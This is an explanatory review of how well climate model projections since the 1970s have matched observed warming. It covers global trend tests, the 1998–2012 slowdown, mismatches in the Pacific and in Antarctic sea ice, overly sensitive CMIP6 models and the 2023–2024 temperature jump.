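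In 1971 Rasool and Schneider projected very little warming, using a climate sensitivity of only 0.8 °C. By 1975 Schneider had traced this to two faults in how the model handled radiation, and Schneider and Thompson's 1981 version was far more accurate. This failure is more encouraging than some of the successes, because Schneider found the error by checking the physics, before there was enough warming to reveal it.

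Most of the 17 projections didn't come directly from the kind of climate model that forecasters now use, which is the larger difficulty in using them to judge today's forecasts. Ten came from energy-balance models, which treat the planet as one or a few boxes that gain and lose heat. The first three IPCC projections also came from such models, tuned to imitate full climate models. The other four came from two full models, and three of those four are Hansen's scenarios.

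Schmidt thinks the success of both kinds of model should increase confidence that current models are right for mostly the right reasons. He has a point, because the simple and full models share an account of radiation and heat that has held up in a long test. But if a model made of a few boxes can reproduce the global trend, reproducing it is almost no evidence that a full model gets winds, currents or rainfall right.

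### How demanding was the test?

A forecast of no change is harder to beat in some decades than in others. It was a sensible benchmark in the early 1970s, because global temperature had been level or slightly falling since the 1940s, and a line through the previous 30 years would have projected no warming. Hausfather and colleagues find the skill of the 1970s models particularly impressive for this reason. That judgment seems right even if some of the models' errors cancelled out, because the models predicted a change in the trend, which no method based on past temperatures could have done.

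By 2001 the same benchmark was far too easy to beat. The world had been warming for 25 years at about 0.17 °C per decade, and extending that trend would have predicted later warming as well as the IPCC's 2001 projection did. Up to 2017, the projection warmed at 0.167 °C per decade and observations at 0.17 °C. *Skill and uncertainty in climate models* (Hargreaves, 2010) showed that one early forecast had skill. Schmidt's update of that test compared Hansen's three scenarios with the average of the previous 20 years, and all three did better. In a warming world that average is below the current temperature, so it is even easier to beat.

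Another of McKitrick's objections was that the eruption of Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the early part of the record and so made the later trend steeper. When he removed the estimated effects of eruptions and El Niño, the observed trend for 1988–2017 fell from 0.20 to 0.15 °C per decade. Scenario B and the 1990 IPCC projection were then significantly too warm, and the 1995 projection significantly too cool.

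Pinatubo distorts trends that start just before it, but by McKitrick's own test, the difference between 0.20 and 0.15 °C per decade is not significant. From 1995 to 2017, when Pinatubo matters much less, the trend is 0.19 °C per decade with or without the correction. Temperatures since 2017 are also evidence against a rate as low as 0.15 °C per decade.

He also objects on statistical grounds. Forcing climbs steadily without returning to an average, while temperature, he argues, fluctuates around a trend, so a regression of one on the other can look much more precise than it is. When he used year-to-year changes instead, the margins of error for the observed response included zero, negative values and implausibly high ones. He concluded that the records are too short for the purpose.

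The regression on yearly changes goes too far because it removes the slow rise that the two series share and leaves mostly the effect of El Niño. McKitrick concedes that it discards a lot of information. He may still be right that the published margins are too narrow. With wider margins, more projections would count as consistent, so the models wouldn't look worse, but the count of 14 out of 17 would be weaker evidence for them.

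The track record of the 17 projections is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were largely tested against the same warming. Those from 1970, 1971 and 1972 were all compared with the warming up to 2000, and the rest mostly with the warming up to 2017. McKitrick also suspects that a natural swing from an unusually cold 1970s added to the warming, so that models without the swing needed too high a sensitivity to match it. A single period of warming can't settle whether he is right. But a swing of that kind should have reversed by now, and the world has kept warming, faster than before.

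### Independent checks

Hausfather and colleagues could test only published projections, and researchers might have kept their worse ones to themselves. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) provides a partial check. It applies the same method to 16 projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, many in internal memos, and compares them with temperatures up to 2019. Between 63% and 83% were consistent with observations, depending on the measure, and the average skill score was between 0.67 and 0.75. The projected warming averaged 0.20 °C per decade. All the projections came from energy-balance models, so this check does not cover full climate models.

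In 2012, David Frame and Dáithí Stone evaluated the warming projection in the first IPCC report. The report's best estimate was 1.1 °C of warming between 1990 and 2030, which implies about 0.55 °C by 2010. Observed warming over those 20 years was 0.39 °C, according to The Conversation's *20 years on climate change projections have come true*.

The IPCC's 1990 projection was about 40% too warm. It was much closer than a forecast of no change, but extending the trend of the previous 20 years would have come closer still. Frame and Stone themselves said that nobody can know for certain that the prediction was accurate for the right reasons. The IPCC's scientists had not foreseen the collapse of the Soviet Union, the eruption of Pinatubo or the rise of China. Hausfather and colleagues found that the assumed forcing grew 55% too fast, more than enough to explain the excess warming. If the rate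 since 1984 continues, the warming by 2030 will be about 0.9 °C, and the 1990 projection will be about a fifth too high.

A model is less likely to get the regional pattern of warming right by luck than the global average. In 1989 Ronald Stouffer, Syukuro Manabe and Kirk Bryan ran a model with a full ocean under gradually rising carbon dioxide. In the model, the north warmed faster than the south, the land faster than the sea and the Arctic most of all, while warming was slow around Antarctica and in the northern North Atlantic, where water mixes to great depths. In *Assessing temperature pattern projections made in 1989*, Stouffer and Manabe (2017) compared this pattern with the observed change in average temperature from 1961–1990 to 1991–2015 and found that the main features agreed. According to The Independent, they wrote that they hadn't expected the model to be so accurate.

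This is probably better evidence for full climate models than the 17 global trends. A single-box energy-balance model can't simulate regional differences, and the slow warming around Antarctica depends on how the ocean moves. Many newer models get that slow warming wrong. But the agreement is between averages over 25 and 30 years across whole oceans and continents, so it gives little support to a forecast for one country over five years. In *Can we trust climate models?*, Hargreaves and Annan (2014) similarly found the broad pattern of warming credible but saw little evidence of trustworthy predictions at fine scales or over one to ten years.

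### From decades to a few years

Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis. It was the only one that came from an average of many full climate models, and so the most relevant to current forecasts, but they had just ten years of observations to compare it with. The uncertainty of a trend shows why that wasn't enough. If single years scatter around a steady warming by 0.1 °C, the standard error of a trend fitted to $n$ years is

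$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}\ \text{°C per year}$$

If each year's variation is independent, the standard error of a ten-year warming trend is 0.11 °C per decade. The 95% range is then about ±0.2 °C per decade, as large as the trend itself, so a model with no warming and a model with twice the real warming could both match a single decade. For a 30-year trend, the range is ±0.04 °C per decade. The true ranges are wider because warm years tend to follow warm years.

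By the same arithmetic, the choice of model barely affects a five-year forecast of global temperature. The world warms by about 0.1 °C in five years. An error of 30% in the rate, typical of the old projections, comes to 0.03 °C, and so does an error of 27% in the forcing. Conditional and unconditional forecasts are therefore almost the same over five years, unless a large volcano erupts. An ordinary El Niño changes global temperature by several times as much as either error. The old projections are good evidence that the central line of a five-year forecast is about right, but they do not help predict whether 2027 will be above or below it.

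Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, a December 2025 analysis by Hausfather, compares the 2007 projection with temperatures up to that autumn. The projection's 23 models match the observed trend since 1970 almost exactly, although most of that period was already over when modellers ran them in about 2004. For trends that start between 2002 and 2004 or later, which are the real test of prediction, observed warming is above the range that covers 90% of the model runs. Over the past 15 years, the world has warmed at about 0.4 °C per decade. Hausfather thinks natural variability probably caused part of this, because the period begins with a strong La Niña and ends just after an El Niño. He also thinks it is too early to say how much of the faster warming will last.

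## Where observed changes departed from the models

For a dozen or so years before about 2011, the world warmed more slowly than in nearly all model runs, and since then it has warmed faster than in most of them. Some regional mismatches have lasted much longer. Any of these mismatches could come from an error in the models or from a rare climate fluctuation that a correct model would also produce now and then. A model error will make the next forecast less accurate too, whereas a well-calibrated forecast range should already allow for rare fluctuations.

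### How common the mismatches are

Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, reviewed how well models that were not started from observations reproduce observed trends. They sorted 27 features of the climate as follows:

| Verdict | Features | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right direction and size | 10 | Global temperature, marine heatwaves, Arctic warming |
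| Right direction, wrong size | 7 | Arctic sea ice, the contrast between wet and dry parts of the tropics |
| Models and observations disagree | 6 | Tropical Pacific temperatures, Southern Ocean, the winter jet stream over the North Atlantic |
| Too uncertain to judge | 4 | Winter temperatures in central Eurasia |

The models' failures are regional, and most involve winds or ocean currents, while many of their successes are global averages or direct effects of extra heat. For example, western and central Europe has had more summer heat extremes than the models typically simulate, and the air over dry regions has not become moister, although it does in the models.

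The table doesn't give a failure rate, because researchers choose what to compare and can publish a discrepancy more easily than a success. Suppose the models were perfect and someone made 480 comparisons, covering trends in 40 regions, four seasons and three variables. The real trend would fall outside the range of the middle 90% of runs in about 48 of them, and a mismatch that only one run in 500 reproduces would turn up about once. Because neighbouring regions vary together, these chance mismatches would cluster and look like a systematic fault.

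Some reported mismatches have disappeared after a closer look at the data. One study reported that the coldest winter days in the northern mid-latitudes were getting colder, contrary to the models. The dataset had lost weather stations in the warmer, southern part of the region, which made the region as a whole appear to cool over time. Once researchers corrected for this, the observed trend was a slight warming, well within the models' range.

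A mismatch between models and observations is more likely to be a model error if it persists in longer records and appears in several datasets and in related quantities such as winds and air pressure. The best evidence of a model error is a change to the model that removes the mismatch.

### The slow warming of 1998–2012

The most famous mismatch is the slowdown in surface warming after 1998. In its 2013 report, the IPCC compared the trend for 1998–2012 with 114 model runs, 111 of which warmed faster than observed (Lewandowsky, Cowtan and colleagues, 2018, *The 'pause' in global warming in historical context*). The observed rate was about 0.05 °C per decade, while the runs averaged 0.21 °C. Fyfe, Gillett and Zwiers (2014), in *Overestimated global warming over the past 20 years*, judged it unlikely that internal variability alone explained the difference. But the same models reproduced the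 rate of warming over 1900–2012, according to a brief by PCIC, a Canadian climate research centre.

Part of the gap came from flaws in the older temperature datasets. In current datasets, the 1998–2012 trend is 0.12 to 0.14 °C per decade, according to the IPCC's *Human Influence on the Climate System* (2021), a chapter of its next report. This removes about half of the gap. The older datasets lacked Arctic measurements and mishandled a gradual switch from ships to buoys. Buoys read slightly colder, so the ocean seemed to warm less than it did.

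The revision makes the slowdown much less surprising. If single years scatter independently around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, a 15-year trend has a standard error of 0.06 °C per decade. A model that warms at 0.21 °C per decade would then produce a trend as low as 0.05 °C about once in 270 tries, but one as low as 0.12 °C about once in 15. The slowdown is also less surprising because people noticed this period for being slow, and it began with the strong El Niño of 1998. Skeptical Science calls 15 years the shortest period over which trends are worth comparing. A 2015 study described in Carbon Brief's *Claims that climate models overestimate warming are unfounded, study shows* found that chance largely determines whether the real world warms faster or slower than the models over such periods.

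The rest of the gap had at least two causes. The first was that the tropical Pacific turned cool around 1998. Stronger trade winds mixed more heat below the surface, so the ocean kept gaining heat while the surface warmed slowly. *Climate model simulations of the observed early-2000s hiatus of global warming* (Meehl, Teng and Arblaster, 2014) found that 10 of 262 uninitialised runs warmed as slowly during 2000–2013 as the observations available at the time, and the Pacific happened to be cool in those ten as well. When modellers made the eastern tropical Pacific in a model follow its observed temperatures, simulated global warming slowed too.

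The second cause was that the CMIP5 runs used assumed forcings after 2005, which left out several moderate volcanic eruptions and an unusually weak solar minimum around 2009. The IPCC has medium confidence that this contributed, but low confidence in any estimate of how much. In one model, updating most of the forcings made no significant difference to the trend.

Scientists still disagreed in print about whether there had been a slowdown. *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* (Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues, 2016) found that the world warmed significantly more slowly in 2001–2014 than in 1972–2001. Others had found no slowdown when they compared the recent trend with 1950–1999, which includes two decades of nearly flat temperatures. Lewandowsky and colleagues tested whether observations had diverged from the models, using only the data and forcing estimates available at each date.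 They found statistical evidence of a divergence only for 2011–2013, and thought even this depended on questionable methods. Much of the disagreement seems to come from different definitions and datasets, as Medhaug, Stolpe and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reconciling controversies about the 'global warming hiatus'*.

The IPCC now has very high confidence that the slowdown in warming was temporary and that internal variability and natural forcing caused it, though it considers it impossible to single out one cause.

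### Could anyone have forecast the slowdown?

Meehl and colleagues asked what a forecaster in the mid-1990s could have predicted with the models of 2014. They averaged years 3 to 7 of initialised hindcasts from 16 CMIP5 models. In the first part of the test, they used only observations up to the early 1990s, including for the drift correction. The hindcasts did use the greenhouse gas and aerosol concentrations that actually followed, but Meehl and colleagues thought a forecaster could have estimated these fairly well.

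The hindcasts started in 1996 predicted a cool tropical Pacific and a warm North Atlantic for 1998–2002. The predicted temperature pattern over the two oceans correlated with the observed one at 0.75, better than persistence or uninitialised runs. Hindcasts from the later 1990s also showed global warming slowing.

The prediction succeeded, but a forecaster in 1996 would have had little reason to trust it. Of the 28 earlier hindcasts she could have checked in the early 1990s, 18 came closer to the observed global temperature than persistence did. If each hindcast had an even chance of beating persistence, 18 or more would do so 9% of the time, and because the hindcasts overlap, the chance is probably higher. Persistence was also easy to beat here, because it repeats temperatures from about seven years before the target.

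The six forecasts launched from 1986 to 1991 had no skill for the Pacific pattern. Four of them would have been complete by the start of 1996, so a forecaster's latest results at that point would all have been failures. Meehl and colleagues suspect that the models responded badly to the Pinatubo eruption or received faulty forcing data for it. They say the loss of skill would have been hard to anticipate.

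According to Meehl and Teng's *CMIP5 multi-model hindcasts for the mid-1970s shift and early 2000s hiatus* (2014), some of the improvement over uninitialised runs came from correcting the models' excessive warming trend. Their forecast initialised in 2006 had about 16% less warming for 2016–2035 than the uninitialised runs. The world has warmed so fast since 2011 that this reduction probably made the forecast less accurate, although the period has nine years left.

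Another prediction was more accurate. In *Progress on decadal climate prediction*, Henson reports Meehl saying in 2014 that some of the latest runs showed the slowdown in warming ending within a few years. It ended almost at once, with record temperatures in 2015 and 2016. Initialised forecasts of the time also pointed to a lasting switch of the Pacific to its warm state, but that part was wrong, as La Niña returned for three winters from 2020.

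### The eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean

The mismatch in the Pacific continued after the slowdown ended. Simpson and colleagues compared how much more the western tropical Pacific has warmed than the east since 1979 with 495 runs from many models, most of which simulate more warming in the east. Only one run had a trend toward greater western warming as strong as the best estimate from observations, and only 20 reached the low end of the observational uncertainty.

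A mismatch that rare could still be the one chance result in 480 comparisons, but other evidence makes this unlikely. The mismatch appears in several temperature datasets and for various start and end dates. The IPCC also found that the trade-wind circulation strengthened between 1980 and 2014 by more than in the middle 90% of CMIP6 runs. In the hindcasts described earlier, NCAR's modellers reduced the error by using a finer grid. The evidence from longer records is less clear. Large ensembles include temperature trends like the one observed since the 1950s, so a long natural swing may have contributed.

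Researchers have proposed that the models' tropical Pacific is wrong to begin with, so it responds wrongly to warming, or that the error spreads from the Southern Ocean, which has cooled slightly since 1979 while the models show it warming. Experiments give some support to both explanations. Aerosols from industry and volcanoes may also have strengthened the trade winds. Simpson and colleagues say there is no definitive answer and expect several mechanisms to be involved.

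The error also makes the models' success with global temperature less convincing. Runs with more warming in the eastern Pacific tend to warm more globally. Given how little the eastern Pacific has warmed, the models would predict less global warming than has occurred. Some models therefore match the global rate by simulating too much warming in the eastern Pacific and too little elsewhere. If the eastern Pacific now started to warm as they simulate, global temperature might rise faster than they project.

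Rainfall forecasts are affected more directly, because the temperature contrast across the Pacific influences the weather on other continents. A relatively cool eastern Pacific tends to bring drought to the south-western United States and extra rain to Australia and Indonesia. A model that drifts towards a warm eastern Pacific will tend to forecast the opposite. The drift correction can't fully fix this, because the error in the trend makes the drift larger with each later start date.

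### Sea ice

Antarctic sea ice grew until 2014 and then shrank abruptly. Roach and Polvani (2026), in *Persistent Antarctic Sea Ice Biases in CMIP6 Models*, report that it grew by 0.21 to 0.28 million square kilometres per decade from 1979 to 2014, depending on the satellite product. From 2014 to 2024 it shrank by 1.6 to 1.7 million square kilometres per decade.

A run counted as consistent with the observations if its trend fell within one standard error of the observed trend. Only 8 of 462 runs met this test for the ice growth, and 12 of 218 met it for the decline. The range is so narrow that a model whose average growth was exactly right would have only about 40% of its runs inside it, given the typical spread between runs of 0.14 million square kilometres per decade. The actual share for the growth was under 2%. Most of the eight runs that matched the growth had about half the real amount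 of ice or less, and none of the several hundred runs resembled the observations in both periods.

Two earlier papers judged the models more favorably. Holmes and colleagues (2024) fitted one straight line to 1979–2023 and found that the recent losses had made the observed trend consistent with the models again. Roach and Polvani object that a line explains only about a tenth of the variation in such a record. The growth and the collapse largely cancel in the overall trend, so a model can match it without simulating either. W. Liu (2025) found a few models with growing ice and concluded that natural variability could explain the difference between models and observations. But the runs with growing ice were largely the same ones that have far too little ice, so Roach and Polvani have the better case.

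It is still unclear why climate models fail to reproduce the observed changes in Antarctic sea ice. Ocean and ice models driven by observed winds do reproduce them, which suggests that the error comes from the simulated atmosphere or its exchange with the ocean. The CMIP6 models also leave out changes in the Antarctic ice sheet, whose meltwater may have helped the sea ice grow. The satellite record may be too short to show the full range of natural variation. For now, there is no good reason to rely on forecasts of Antarctic sea ice several years ahead.

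The models do better in the Arctic, where they correctly simulate a large loss of sea ice. But a study of the CMIP5 models found that only runs with too much global warming lost ice as fast as observed. Simpson and colleagues therefore count this as a partial success and warn that the models may get the trend right for the wrong reasons. Internal variability probably sped up the observed loss for a time.

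The loss has since slowed. Mark England, Lorenzo Polvani and colleagues reported in 2025 that the September ice area had not declined significantly since 2005. They found similar pauses in many model runs, including high-emission runs, and estimated that this one could last another five to ten years. The pause looks like the kind of fluctuation the models produce, although they didn't forecast its timing.

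Some well-known predictions of an early ice-free Arctic summer failed, but they didn't come from global climate models. Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reconstructed past ice volume with a regional model and extended the downward trend to zero, which gave a date of about 2016, plus or minus three years. The Cambridge physicist Peter Wadhams also extrapolated ice volume and expected the ice to vanish at about the same time. Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remains, and the lowest September extent up to 2025 was about 3.4 million, in 2012. Most global models projected the first ice-free summer decades later, and some scientists criticised them at the time for losing ice too slowly. The global models did much better than the extrapolations because part of the downward trend was a fluctuation.

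### Models that warm too fast

Several CMIP6 models are too sensitive to greenhouse gases. The Canadian CanESM5, for example, has a transient climate response of about 2.7 °C, well above the IPCC's likely range. CanESM5 and the French IPSL-CM6A-LR warmed much faster than the real world between 1981 and 2014. Averaging many runs of such a model doesn't remove the excess warming, so it is a model error rather than a natural fluctuation.

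Earlier IPCC reports had mostly relied on the average and spread of the models. For its 2021 report, the IPCC instead combined the model runs with an assessment of how well each model had reproduced past warming and a separate estimate of the climate's sensitivity. This reduced the influence of the hottest models on the projected global temperature. In 2022 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues noted in *Nature* that many studies of regional impacts still used a plain average of all the models. They suggested leaving out models whose transient response is outside the likely range. Alternatively, researchers can examine each model's climate at a set level of global warming, such as 2 °C, regardless of when the model reaches it.

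These models' errors matter less in forecasts several years ahead, because an error in the warming rate adds up to only a few hundredths of a degree over five years, and the drift correction removes part of that.

### The jump of 2023 and 2024

In December 2022 the Met Office forecast that 2023 would be 1.20 °C above the 1850–1900 average, with a range of 1.08 to 1.32 °C. The observed value was about 1.45 °C, 0.25 °C above the central forecast and 0.13 °C above the top of the range. The error was nearly twice as large as that of the 2007 forecast, which was too warm. The WMO's much wider five-year range included the 2023 value.

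From April 2023 to March 2024, the average sea surface temperature was 0.25 °C above the previous record, according to Terhaar, Burger and colleagues in *Record sea surface temperature jump in 2023–2024 unlikely but not unexpected* (2025). The largest earlier margin was 0.16 °C, in 2015–2016. To estimate how rare the jump was, Terhaar and colleagues generated very long artificial series with the observed trend, variability and year-to-year persistence. A 0.25 °C jump occurred about once in 512 years (95% range 205 to 1,185), which implies about a 5% chance of one in the 25 years after 2000. No jump of that size occurred in series without the warming trend.

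They then searched 270 runs from 35 climate models for the years 2000 to 2040 and found 11 such jumps in 11,070 simulated years, or about one in 1,000. Since the two estimates overlap, they concluded that the models can produce such events. All 11 simulated jumps came with a strong El Niño. However, the observed North Atlantic temperature beat its own record by 0.42 °C, compared with at most 0.33 °C in the simulated jumps.

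El Niño clearly contributed, but it wasn't especially strong. The index of Pacific temperature that Terhaar and colleagues used reached 1.3 °C in 2023–2024, compared with 1.9 °C in 2015–2016 and 1.7 °C in 1997–1998. Background warming over the eight years since the previous record accounts for about half of the 0.25 °C record margin, or a little more. The three La Niña winters before 2023 may also have mattered. Raghuraman and colleagues (2024) found that year-to-year jumps in global temperature as large as that of 2022–2023 are uncommon in simulations with internal variability alone, at 1.6%, but that the share rose to about 10% when an El Niño followed a prolonged La Niña.

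Helge Goessling, Thomas Rackow and Thomas Jung argued in *Science* in 2024 that a loss of low cloud, especially over the northern oceans, explained much of the rest. With less cloud, the planet reflects less sunlight. They estimated that 2023 would have been 0.23 °C cooler if the planet had stayed as reflective as it was at the end of 2020. This figure can't be added to the effect of El Niño, because El Niño changes clouds too. The estimate also doesn't explain why the clouds declined.

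Cleaner shipping fuel is one possible reason for the miss. In 2020, international rules cut the sulphur limit for ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%, and with fewer sulphur particles, clouds over shipping routes reflect less light. The model scenarios didn't include this drop. Published estimates of the forcing are mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 watts per square metre. Assuming a transient warming of 1.8 °C for 3.7 watts per square metre, that gives 0.05 to 0.10 °C of warming, and less after only three years. Shipping could therefore explain a modest part of the miss, perhaps more in the North Atlantic. Friedrich Burger, one of Terhaar's co-authors, said in the University of Bern's *Why the ocean temperature has suddenly risen* that cleaner fuel and fewer clouds may have contributed, but that models can produce such a jump without them.

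Models can produce the jump, but that doesn't show that chance caused it. Satellite measurements show that the planet's energy surplus, the heat it absorbs minus the heat it loses, has grown faster since 2001 than the models simulate, so the models may be missing more than a single El Niño. If the clouds are thinning because the world is warming, warming will continue to outpace the models. If the change in shipping fuel caused the thinning, the effect is a one-time step. If internal variability caused it, some of the cloud should return.

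Terhaar and colleagues made a prediction that can help decide between these. They expected sea surface temperatures to return to typical pre-jump levels by September 2025, or at least to fall back to the long-term trend within a few years. If neither happened, they wrote, the event would no longer be consistent with the models. The year 2025 had no El Niño, yet at 1.43 °C it was warmer than every year before 2023, which counts somewhat against a quick return. The record El Niño of 2026 has interrupted the test, and the next fair comparison must wait for the cooler years that follow.
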